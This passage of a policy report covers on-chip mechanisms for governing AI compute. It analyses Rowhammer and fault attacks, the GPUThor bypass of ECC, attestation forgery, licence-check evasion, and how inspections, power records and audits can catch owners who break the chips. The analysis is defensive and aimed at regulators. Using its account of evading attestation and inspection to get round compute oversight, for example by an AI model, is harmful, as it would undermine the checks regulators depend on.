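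Part of the disagreement comes from simulation errors. Kim and colleagues found that one earlier study had applied the longer waiting times but not the shorter ones that PRAC also allows. Correcting this error reduced the study's estimate from 9.7% to 5.8%. The memory in Kim and colleagues' own study also ran at a moderate speed, and Woo and colleagues would expect an effect smaller than 14% at that speed.

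The desktop result is the better evidence for DDR5 at that speed, but it covers only the change in timing. The memory in those machines had no counters. Samsung once estimated that counters would enlarge the core of a DRAM chip by about 9%. Samsung helped fund the desktop study and employs two of its authors. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) describes a variant that stores the counters separately and avoids much of the delay, but can use over 10% more energy.

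### Refreshing rows at random

Refresh management needs fewer counters than per-row tracking because it counts activations for a whole bank, but the memory then has to identify which rows to protect.

MINT, a proposed Rowhammer defense, randomly selects which activated rows trigger a protective refresh. If it selects one activation out of every 72, a row activated once in each group has a 1.4% chance of selection per group, so an attacker might hammer it for many rounds before the memory responds. MINT can compensate by refreshing more often, but this slows harmless programs too.

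Woo and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, propose a design called PrISM, which samples seven of every 72 activations and keeps the results for 41 rounds. If a row appears again in that time, the memory gives it an extra refresh. A row that appears once in every round has a chance of about 1 − (1 − 7/72)⁴¹, or over 98%, of having been sampled at least once in that history. Ordinary programs seldom trigger the extra refreshes because they don't return to the same rows so persistently.

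The simulated slowdowns for programs that use memory heavily were as follows:

| Activations needed to flip a bit | PRAC | MINT | PrISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 22% | 1.4% | Not given |
| 500 | About 22% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| 250 | About 22% | 17.5% | 2.5% |

In the GPUHammer tests, flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations, so the lower-overhead defences might leave a comfortable margin on today's GDDR6. But all the overhead figures are for DDR5, and Lin and colleagues note that nobody has explored the overhead of such defences on GPUs, which use memory much more intensively.

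As a rough guide to what developers would tolerate, Petrie and Aarne guess that a governance mechanism could add 1% to 2% to costs in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. A 14% loss of speed would mean buying about 16% more chips for the same work, while a 1% loss would fit even the strictest of these limits. Whether a regulator can realistically ask for PRAC could therefore depend on which of the two estimates is right.

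### Standards and products

JEDEC, which sets memory standards, introduced PRAC as an option in DDR5 (JEDEC, 2024). Woo and colleagues consider its commercial adoption uncertain, though it may become mandatory in DDR6. JEDEC also included PRAC in its low-power standard, LPDDR6, published in July 2025, and is preparing a version for data centres and accelerated computing (JEDEC, 2026).

HBM4 is the most relevant standard for AI accelerators. According to an April 2025 announcement on Business Wire, it adds directed refresh management, which lets the memory controller identify a row whose neighbours need refreshing. The defence works only if the accelerator's controller uses it, and CPUs have not used a similar DDR5 command.

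Researchers have shown that some GDDR6 cards already use refresh management, and they turned the delays it causes into a side channel. Woo and colleagues also cite work in which Rowhammer defences enabled denial-of-service attacks. A regulator would usually accept these side effects in exchange for correct data.

Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes it as an open question whether DDR5's existing defences can withstand sophisticated attackers. A regulator should therefore ask for tests on the finished product as well as compliance with the standard.

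### Stronger error correction and integrity checks

The ECC on NVIDIA's workstation cards fails when three bits flip in the same small block. Chipkill can correct many wrong bits at once if they all come from the same memory chip. Lin and colleagues expect Chipkill to make GPUs more resistant to Rowhammer, but warn that it may take up considerable memory and bandwidth, as the existing ECC does.

Cryptographic integrity checks use a secret key to detect changes. When the processor writes a block of data, it uses the key to compute a tag and stores the tag with the data. When it reads the block, it computes the tag again and compares the two. Unlike ECC, which always misses certain combinations of flips, a 64-bit tag gives any change only a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing, and an attacker without the key can't work out which changes would pass.

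SGX checks its memory for tampering, and it provides evidence that such checks work against Rowhammer. An owner could still use Rowhammer to interrupt a governance mechanism, but not to make it accept a false usage count. The tags used to detect tampering don't alone prevent someone from restoring an old value together with its old tag, so a usage counter would also need protection against replay.

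Designers might skip these checks for HBM because it sits inside the processor's package, where an attacker can't easily tap the connection. Lee and colleagues report that some GPU security designs trust such memory for this reason. The placement helps protect against physical probes, but a Rowhammer attack doesn't need access to the connection.

Nobody has published measurements of the overhead that Chipkill or integrity checks add on a current AI accelerator. But a governance mechanism may not need to protect the whole memory. A designer could check only the small region that holds a count or a list of rules, and leave the model's weights unchecked.

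### Limits on voltage and clock speed

Voltage and frequency attacks use controls that are normally available to the owner's software. A designer can build a safe range into the power and clock circuits so that requests outside it have no effect. Intel's voltage lock on CPUs is weaker because a BIOS setting turns it on. With fixed limits, an accelerator's owner would lose some freedom to save power or run the chip faster, but there is little public evidence on how large that loss would be.

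Caliptra's specification is less strict. It allows code elsewhere on the chip to set up the clock before Caliptra's firmware starts, but requires Caliptra to record a measurement of that code. A verifier can then reject a chip with unapproved clock settings. The measurement reveals a change at start-up but does not prevent it, and it might not reveal a later one.

Software can also tolerate some faults. Most programs store "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, so a single flipped bit can turn a rejected signature into an accepted one. OpenTitan's start-up code instead uses the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4, which differ in eight bits. It also repeats important checks immediately. These precautions help against both Rowhammer and voltage faults, and they add only a few instructions.

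### Redundancy

Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting each accelerator with several guarantee processors from different manufacturers. They would all run the same instructions and compare outputs. With three, two correct processors could outvote one that had suffered a fault or contained a backdoor. The owner would pay for the extra processors, and a compromised one might be able to disrupt the accelerator. Voting also wouldn't catch a mistake in the instructions themselves, because all three processors would make it.

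The embedded off-switch uses much more redundancy. If an attack unlocked 99% of a chip's 10,000 security blocks, about 100 would still be locked, and Petrie argues that even a few broken parts would spoil the chip's calculations.

This argument is strongest if the blocks fail independently. Identical circuits could share a design flaw, and a change in the supply voltage could affect thousands of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends varying the circuits and their layout, and running the blocks' checks at random times so that a brief fault can't hit them all. Each variation adds design and testing work, though the blocks take up very little of the chip.

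### What a proof covers

Formal verification can prove that a design satisfies a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, makes a strong case for verification based on HACMS, a 2013–2017 programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) concludes that it is possible to write software with no exploitable bugs, and that in the software domain "the defender just wins". He expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper. One large task he proposes is to verify NVIDIA's drivers and add them to seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

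Recent findings support his view that ordinary testing isn't enough. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search OpenTitan, Caliptra and a related firmware project, OpenPRoT. Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The count includes missing precautions that an attacker could exploit only with some additional ability, and a bug could count without a demonstrated attack on a real device. Even so, 64 is a large number for projects whose main purpose is security.

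In a test on 34 known Caliptra bugs, even the best model missed 17. When another model scanned the same firmware five times, 16 of the 25 issues it reported appeared in only one scan. A chip's owner could run such scans too, and might find flaws the manufacturer's scans missed. Flaws in the permanent start-up code or the circuits stay in every chip already sold, so the manufacturer has to find them before production.

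A proof covers only the properties written in the specification. Of the 34 known bugs, 15 belonged to categories such as missing permission checks and faulty signature checks. A proof can rule out a missing permission check only if the specification states who may issue each command.

A proof also depends on a model of the hardware. Rowhammer violates the assumption that memory keeps what a program stored, and a voltage fault violates the assumption that an adder always adds correctly. The proof would still be valid for the model, but the hardware would no longer match it. Dalrymple acknowledges this limit and is less certain that anyone can secure hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks.

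Designers can include faults in the model they use to verify a chip. *SYNFI* (2022) analysed OpenTitan's design before manufacture to check that its countermeasures against faults worked as intended. But someone has to decide how many faults the model allows and where. An engineer could correctly prove that a GPU's ECC repairs any one flipped bit in a block and detects any two, but that proof would not cover the three flips GPUThor used to bypass ECC.

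### What separation leaves open

A security processor on the same chip as an accelerator may share its power supply and clock. The security processor's power use can then leak information about its secrets even if its timing doesn't. Lee and colleagues cite research in which attackers measured power through a software interface, without touching the device. A designer could remove that interface, make its readings less precise, or use cryptographic circuits whose power use varies little.

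Moving the security processor to a separate chip with its own power supply and clock could help protect it from software attacks, but its connection to the accelerator would be easier to tamper with. The CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can bypass such a chip's checks by placing a device on the connection.

Firmware bugs remain possible in either place. Caliptra's firmware handles more than 100 types of command from the rest of the chip. MacDonald and colleagues describe a flaw that made the firmware accept some of these commands without checking the sender's privileges. This could have let an attacker use it to read or write memory of their choice. Supporting fewer commands would reduce this risk but also limit what a regulator could have the processor do.

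Even a perfectly isolated processor may have little information about the workload. Caliptra signs measurements it receives from other parts of the chip. If a measurement is wrong, Caliptra can sign a false statement even though its signing key is protected.

Petrie and Aarne compare several places to put a monitor. A management module that plugs into the server would be fairly easy to replace with a governance version and can already monitor the board's power use. But it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A processor on the accelerator could monitor much more, but only the manufacturer could add or reprogram it, and an outside auditor would find it harder to check.

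Power readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware, and they may help distinguish training from other work. A regulator couldn't learn from them which model the chip was training or what data it used. The monitor would need access to the accelerator's memory, instructions or network traffic to determine that, and each added connection would give the owner's software another way to send the monitor misleading data.

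## Can a mechanism that may be broken still support AI policy?

A mechanism that may be broken can still support some AI policies, because it can make cheating expensive or risky even if it doesn't stop every attack. It could help deter chip smuggling or check whether a company is obeying domestic law. A treaty between rival states would need much stronger assurance, and at first much of that assurance would have to come from inspections and other evidence outside the chip.

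### Grading adversaries by their resources

Ansari argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no label, because a chip that stops one attacker may not stop another. He sorts adversaries into three tiers:

| Adversary | Attacks Ansari expects | Standard the hardware should meet |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial companies | Changing firmware where secure boot is weak, disguising workloads, exploiting mistakes in licence checks | Cheating costs more than complying |
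| Well-funded groups other than states | Physical attacks on selected chips, such as measuring power use to find a key or disturbing the voltage during a licence check | Cheating costs more than complying |
| States | Opening, probing and rewiring chips; inserting a backdoor before chips leave the factory | Tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari thinks that signed firmware, secure boot and similar techniques can in principle deal with attacks by companies, and chips such as the H100 already have some of these protections. A state could defeat a single chip's physical defences, but he considers it implausible that even a state would edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about backdoors, because one change during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run.

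Software-initiated attacks don't fit well into these tiers. Ansari treats side channels and voltage faults mainly as laboratory work, and he relies on the cost of attacking each chip to hold states back. But most of the cost of a software attack goes into discovering it. To use invented figures, suppose that a physical attack costs $5,000 per chip, while a software attack costs $5 million to develop and almost nothing to repeat. The software attack would cost ten times as much as the physical one for 100 chips, but a tenth as much for 10,000. If someone publishes working code, other attackers avoid most of the development cost.

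A regulator should therefore ask who could use a software attack once it is published, as well as who could discover it. Discovering SGAxe took specialists, but they then set up a Twitter bot that anyone could use to get a false attestation report.

GPUThor would be harder to copy from one card to another, because each card needs its own search for usable errors, which took Lin and colleagues about four days on an A6000. But the owner of 10,000 such cards could search them all at once. If every card had a usable error, the fleet would lose about four days of work, or 0.4% of a three-year service life.

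### What an update can repair

A manufacturer can fix a firmware bug by releasing new firmware, and a verifier can stop accepting a stolen key. Neither step changes the memory cells or circuits in chips that customers already own. Ansari, citing the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, notes that cryptography built into hardware can't be updated either, so if an algorithm becomes unsafe, owners have to replace the hardware that uses it.

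The embedded off-switch's fixed circuits prevent the owner from rewriting the licence check, but they also prevent the manufacturer from repairing it.

Software can sometimes work around a hardware flaw. Lin and colleagues mention CPU defences that keep sensitive data away from memory other programs use, or limit how fast a program can activate a memory row. These might work on GPUs with driver support. However, the owner controls the driver, so a regulator would want such limits in signed firmware that the owner can't replace.

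If no workaround exists, the verifier can refuse to trust reports from the affected model. Honest owners would then have chips that still work but that they can no longer use to prove compliance. A company that replaces its chips evenly over three years would still have the old design in half of its fleet 18 months after a fixed version went on sale. A regulator might prefer to keep accepting reports from the old chips and ask for more evidence of other kinds.

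### How GPUThor became public

In its July 2025 notice about GPUHammer, NVIDIA wrote that the researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026)). That was correct for the attacks known at the time, but on 29 April 2026 Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA that they had found a way to bypass ECC.

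NVIDIA asked the researchers to wait until 25 August before publishing. According to The Next Web, the company released its new security notice on 21 August, the paper came out on the 25th, and the researchers planned to release the attack code on 15 November. NVIDIA therefore had 118 days to prepare before the paper came out, and its customers had another 82 days before the planned code release.

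Those 118 days led to advice but no patch. The Next Web reports that a complete fix needs stronger error correction or better Rowhammer defences in future GPU memory. OSG noted in August that GPUThor had no CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track a known vulnerability. A regulation requiring owners to fix every flaw with a CVE number would not have covered GPUThor.

Lin and colleagues also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division before publication. This is sensible for cloud security, because those companies have customers to protect. But under compute governance they would also be among the largest owners of regulated chips, so some of the companies a regulator has to check could learn of a flaw months before the public, and perhaps before the regulator. A regulator that relies on chips for evidence would need to be among the first to be told.

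### When the owner refuses an update

An owner who benefits from a flaw has a reason not to install the fix. CNAS (2024) proposed operating licences partly for such cases, including when a chip's user refuses legally required verification. If each new licence requires current firmware, the owner can't refuse the update indefinitely without letting the licence expire. The penalty can be partial. In a RAND design that Ansari summarises, a GPU with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance.

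A chip with a security flaw has to enforce its own repair. If the flaw lets the owner bypass the licence check, an expired licence has no effect. If the flaw lets the owner forge reports, the chip can appear to have installed an update it never received.

A verifier should therefore not rely on a version number alone. Attestation keys that change with the firmware or microcode, like those on the H100 and Intel's processors, are stronger evidence, unless the owner has stolen the secret from which the chip derives them. In that case, the regulator would have to rely on measures outside the chip, such as inspecting the data centre or blocking further purchases.

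Updates are harder to arrange between states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses limited lifetimes for updates to the rules, so that everyone stays up to date, and extensions when the parties disagree. But if an update needs signatures from three of five governments, any three can block it, and a government that was exploiting a flaw would have a reason to delay the fix.

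Governments could also object to an urgent security update in good faith. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips, and an update could be used to introduce such a flaw. Treaty members would probably need to agree in advance on how to review emergency fixes and how long reviews may take.

### Will AI find hardware flaws faster?

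AI greatly increased the number of software flaws that researchers found in 2026, including flaws in security chips, such as those MacDonald and colleagues found in OpenTitan and Caliptra. There appears to be no public report of AI discovering a new Spectre- or Rowhammer-type attack. Lin and colleagues say a conversation with Kaveh Razavi, who also worked on Branch Privilege Injection, inspired GPUThor.

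Flaws in hardware behaviour are probably slower to find than flaws in software. Thousands of AI agents can search source code at once without access to the chip. A Rowhammer researcher needs the physical card, and the manufacturer often keeps the details of its defences secret. GPUThor hammered each memory bank for 24 hours.

These obstacles may not last, especially for a company with thousands of accelerators, which can run far more experiments than a university group. Some of the work is also fairly routine. GPUThor adapted a type of attack that had worked on CPUs for years, and AI agents could help test which other CPU techniques work on newer accelerators. Ansari describes automated tools that used mathematical analysis of programs to rediscover flaws people had found by hand in small TEEs.

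It would be safer for a regulator to decide in advance what to do if a chip model suddenly becomes untrustworthy, because the next piece of security advice may not stay valid for as long as NVIDIA's advice on ECC did.

### Supporters and sceptics

In December 2024, CNAS described hardware-enabled mechanisms as a promising tool and pointed out that companies already use related ones. The iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and many video games use a security chip in the player's computer. The iPhone and the video games are the closer precedents for governance because they restrict the device's owner. But someone cheating at a game has far fewer resources than an AI company or a state.

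*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that "no credible efforts" could get around them. Petrie and Aarne are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, but Ansari quotes their warning that early versions "may need to compromise on security". They expect strong physical protection to take several years. In effect, the flexHEG researchers are recommending a research programme whose first products would not meet their own 2024 standard.

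RAND's 2024 report, as Ansari quotes it, also calls for more research on keeping these mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chip. O'Gara and colleagues, whose paper came out of an interdisciplinary workshop, present much of the subject as open questions. Ansari concludes that governments should fund the research but not pass laws that assume the mechanisms already exist. He argues that unenforceable mandates would damage a regulator's credibility.

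Lennart Heim, who helped develop the case for compute governance, has urged restraint for other reasons. According to Ansari, he and two co-authors consider compute governance "particularly important" but warn that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that central control could entrench existing power inequalities. The 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Heim co-wrote, calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Heim's concerns about power and liberty would apply even if nobody could break the chip. An insecure mechanism makes the trade-off worse, because honest users still give up some privacy while determined cheats evade enforcement.

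### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA rejects any mechanism that would let an outsider disable its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, set out this position in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in them, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the Clipper chip.

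Reber's strongest argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Someone who could block or corrupt the licences might stop many chips at once, and he notes that hospitals and air-traffic systems use NVIDIA GPUs. CNAS would reduce this risk by using operating licences mainly on specialised data-centre AI chips. That would not affect most scanners and radars, but it would not protect services that run in those data centres.

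The argument has less force against mechanisms that only report. Reber objects to controls that can disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent". An owner can know about a location check, and a chip that fails one doesn't have to stop working. Four months after the statement, NVIDIA itself announced software that could indicate which country a chip is in, though customers would choose whether to use it.

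Reber also cites Spectre and Meltdown as a model of how to handle vulnerabilities, writing that governments and industry responded "with speed and unity to eliminate the risk". This is roughly fair for Meltdown, which operating systems could largely block, but wrong about Spectre. Researchers published Branch Privilege Injection only three months before his statement, VMScape a month after it, and TONTOU in August 2026. The response has not been especially united either, since AMD and Intel reacted differently to TONTOU.

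The actual history of Spectre supports Reber's broader warning better than his own account of that history does. If eight years of work by the whole industry have not eliminated a hardware flaw, governments should be cautious about requiring new hardware features that could contain more flaws. But the same history weakens any claim that existing chips are secure enough to leave alone.

### Deterring smuggling

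A location check can help even if some people can defeat it, because a smuggler wants to make a profit. The smuggler in the CNAS example moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China. If a software attack on the location check had failed on 1% of those chips, 24 of them could have revealed the diversion. The smuggler could have kept all the chips offline, but then 2,400 chips would have stopped responding to the check at about the same time.

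The final buyer may be much more capable than the smuggler. Once the chips are in a country that won't cooperate, the exporting government can't inspect them or fine their owner. It also can't make the owner install an update, unless the chips need licences and the licence check still works. An old flaw could therefore remain useful to the buyer for as long as the chips last.

Export rules could allow larger sales of more secure chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a low limit on certain exports to less trusted countries and a higher limit, perhaps 1,700 chips, for chip models that the US Commerce Department certifies as "High Security". If researchers broke a certified model's security, the department could withdraw its certificate and limit future sales. It would still have lost some control over the chips already exported, so the higher limit should reflect how much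 damage those chips could do.

### Checking a domestic rule

Ansari rates workload attestation in a TEE as a strong fit for domestic regulation, even though it is the mechanism most exposed to published software attacks. He rates it only as applicable with caveats for a treaty. The difference makes sense because a domestic regulator has legal authority over the company and can get evidence from other sources.

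Cloud providers already keep billing and fraud-detection records that include which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power and network capacity those chips needed. Ansari cites classifiers that used this kind of data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured how well the classifiers work when an owner disguises the workload.

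A company that forged an attestation would also have to make its bills and power records match. This is easier for a company that owns its data centre than for a customer renting chips from an independent cloud provider. The regulator might therefore accept attestation alone from the customer but require an outside power meter or regular inspections from the company with its own data centre.

### Verifying a treaty

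A state could own the chips, employ the attackers and control inspectors' access to the site. It might also discover a software attack and keep it secret for years. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs, including on-chip metering and flexHEG, are the least mature. He expects them to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Governments can require such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and he estimates that this could end between about 2032 and 2036. Governments that wait for a mechanism nobody can break could therefore lose the chance to require any.

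How much a broken chip matters depends on what the treaty restricts. According to Aarne and Petrie, a state would have to compromise many chips to get around limits on AI development. To take a powerful model out of the governed hardware, it might need to compromise only one. A cap on training compute could therefore survive a few successful attacks, but a single attack might be enough to break a promise that a model will never leave the protected chips.

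### Evidence from outside the chip

Aarne and Petrie don't expect flexHEG's enclosure to be perfectly tamper-proof at first, so they would add other checks. An international body would keep a register of chips and inspect some of them at random. Cameras would monitor the installed clusters, and each chip would record when its power was on and verify its approximate location. Intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres and for AI researchers whose behaviour had suddenly changed.

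Random checks can be effective even if they cover few chips. If inspectors examine a share *p* of all chips and an owner has compromised *n* of them, the chance of examining at least one compromised chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie apply this to factory testing, where testing one device in 1,000 would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63% of the time. Inspectors who examined 1% of a fleet would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one of 300 compromised chips.

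However, inspectors also have to recognise a compromised chip when they examine one, and a software attack can leave the enclosure and its seals intact. If inspectors detected the attack on only one in ten of the compromised chips they examined, the chance of catching the owner would fall from 95% to 26%. They would have to examine ten times as many chips to bring it back to 95%.

Some of the other checks can also miss software attacks. Cameras can show someone removing a chip, and a gap in the power record can suggest that someone took it away to open it, but an owner can run a software attack while the chip stays in its rack with the power on.

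Checks that don't depend only on the chip's own report, such as audits of training snapshots, are more useful here. In a version by Yonadav Shavit that Ansari summarises, the two sides would run these audits on a neutral cluster that both trust. An owner who had taken control of their own chips would still need to produce snapshots consistent with the training they declared. Since snapshots can't reveal an undeclared run, inspectors would also need to account for the site's chips and electricity.

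Suppose, again with invented figures, that chip reports would expose half of all secret training runs and electricity records would expose 80%. If the two kinds of evidence fail independently, a secret run has a 10% chance of escaping both. If a software attack makes the chip reports worthless, that chance doubles to 20%, but the electricity records would still expose most secret runs. If the chips were the only source of evidence, every secret run would go undetected after the same attack.

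This benefit disappears if one attack can defeat both sources. Power readings from the accelerator's firmware might fail along with its attestation, but a meter on the building's electricity supply would not.

Chip inspectors also have fewer tools than nuclear arms inspectors. Ansari notes that AI chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect only with the consent of the states involved. Aarne and Petrie propose letting security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices and attack them. This could give inspectors early warning of software attacks, which they would be unlikely to notice unless they knew what to look for.
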